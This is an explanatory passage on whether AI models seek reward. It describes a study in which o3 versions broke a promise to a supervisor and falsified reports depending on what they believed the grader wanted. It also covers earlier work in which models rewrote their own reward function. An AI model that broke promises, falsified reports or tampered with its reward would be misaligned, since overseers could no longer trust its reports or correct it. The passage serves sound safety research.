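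Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, have since found a way to test for something close to reward seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that pursues the grader's approval and one that does what its developers intend will behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. So they changed what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who want honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. The documents didn't describe how AI models behave, so the copies had no described behaviour to imitate.

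Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, in a situation where it could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. The researchers did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, both from a training run without safety training:

| Version | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
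|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a report, the late version's honesty again depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. During training, the models also became more likely to side with the grader over users, company leaders or European law on harmless matters of coding style. Their preferences among the other three changed comparatively little, so they hadn't just become more responsive to authority in general.

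Højmark and colleagues also tested a model that tampered with tests because of how others had trained it. In one comparison of coding styles, it shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. This suggests it had learned something more general than a few tricks for cheating.

These results are good evidence that a model's beliefs about its grader can select and adjust its actions, as a goal would. But they come from one training run and mostly short tasks, and learning from the documents might have changed the models in other ways. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please company leaders. The method mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, though it often failed for the one trained to please users.

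The results also don't show that reward is the models' final goal. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding retraining. Turner's definition requires a choice between a higher reward number and a finished task, which none of the models faced. His theory could even explain the findings, because reward would strengthen thoughts about the grader that a model has just before it succeeds.

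The best-known test of tampering with the reward itself dates from 2024, when Carson Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), this happened in fewer than 1 per cent of trials, and further training against cheating didn't eliminate it. Turner sees the low rate as support for his view. But according to the same review, such a series of tasks may not arise in normal training, so we can't infer much from the rate about how often other models would tamper.

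An earlier and much simpler case shows how a learned goal can differ from the rewarded one. In 2023, Turner and others examined a network that had learned to solve mazes with cheese always near the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They could also redirect it by changing internal activity that tracked the cheese. At least two influences that depended on the situation seemed to guide its behaviour, much as shard theory would predict. But the network had no way to represent its reward, so this case couldn't show whether a more capable agent would seek reward.

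### An experiment that could separate them

A decisive experiment would make an agent choose between reward and the thing it has learned to pursue. The agent has to understand the choice without having practised it, since otherwise its choice might just reflect earlier reinforcement. The two kinds of agent should then behave differently:

| Choice | Reward seeker | Agent with a learned preference for the task |
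|---|---|---|
| A high score without the task, or the task without a score | Takes the score | Does the task |
| A permanent change that makes doing nothing highly rewarding | Accepts | Refuses |

Højmark and colleagues' method could create the necessary beliefs in a language model. The model would also have to believe that the score had no effect on its future training or use. If the model still chose the score, it would be less likely to want the score only as a means to something else. A single choice wouldn't be enough to show that the model seeks reward. Turner suggested in 2025 that a reward seeker should choose reward over the task more than 70 per cent of the time across many kinds of task.

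Testing whether rats want the reward signal itself is difficult because receiving it may also train them. An experimenter could avoid this problem by teaching a thirsty rat in stages. First, the rat learns that pressing a lever turns on a tone and pulling a chain turns on a light, with no reward for either. The experimenter then removes the lever and chain and teaches the rat that the tone comes before water and the light comes before stimulation of its dopamine neurons, strong enough to exceed their response to water. When the lever and chain return, neither action has ever led to water or stimulation, so the rat's first choice depends on what it has inferred. Pulling the chain might mean that the rat wants the stimulation, or that the stimulation has made the light attractive. Pressing the lever would be good evidence that the rat wants the water more than the signal.
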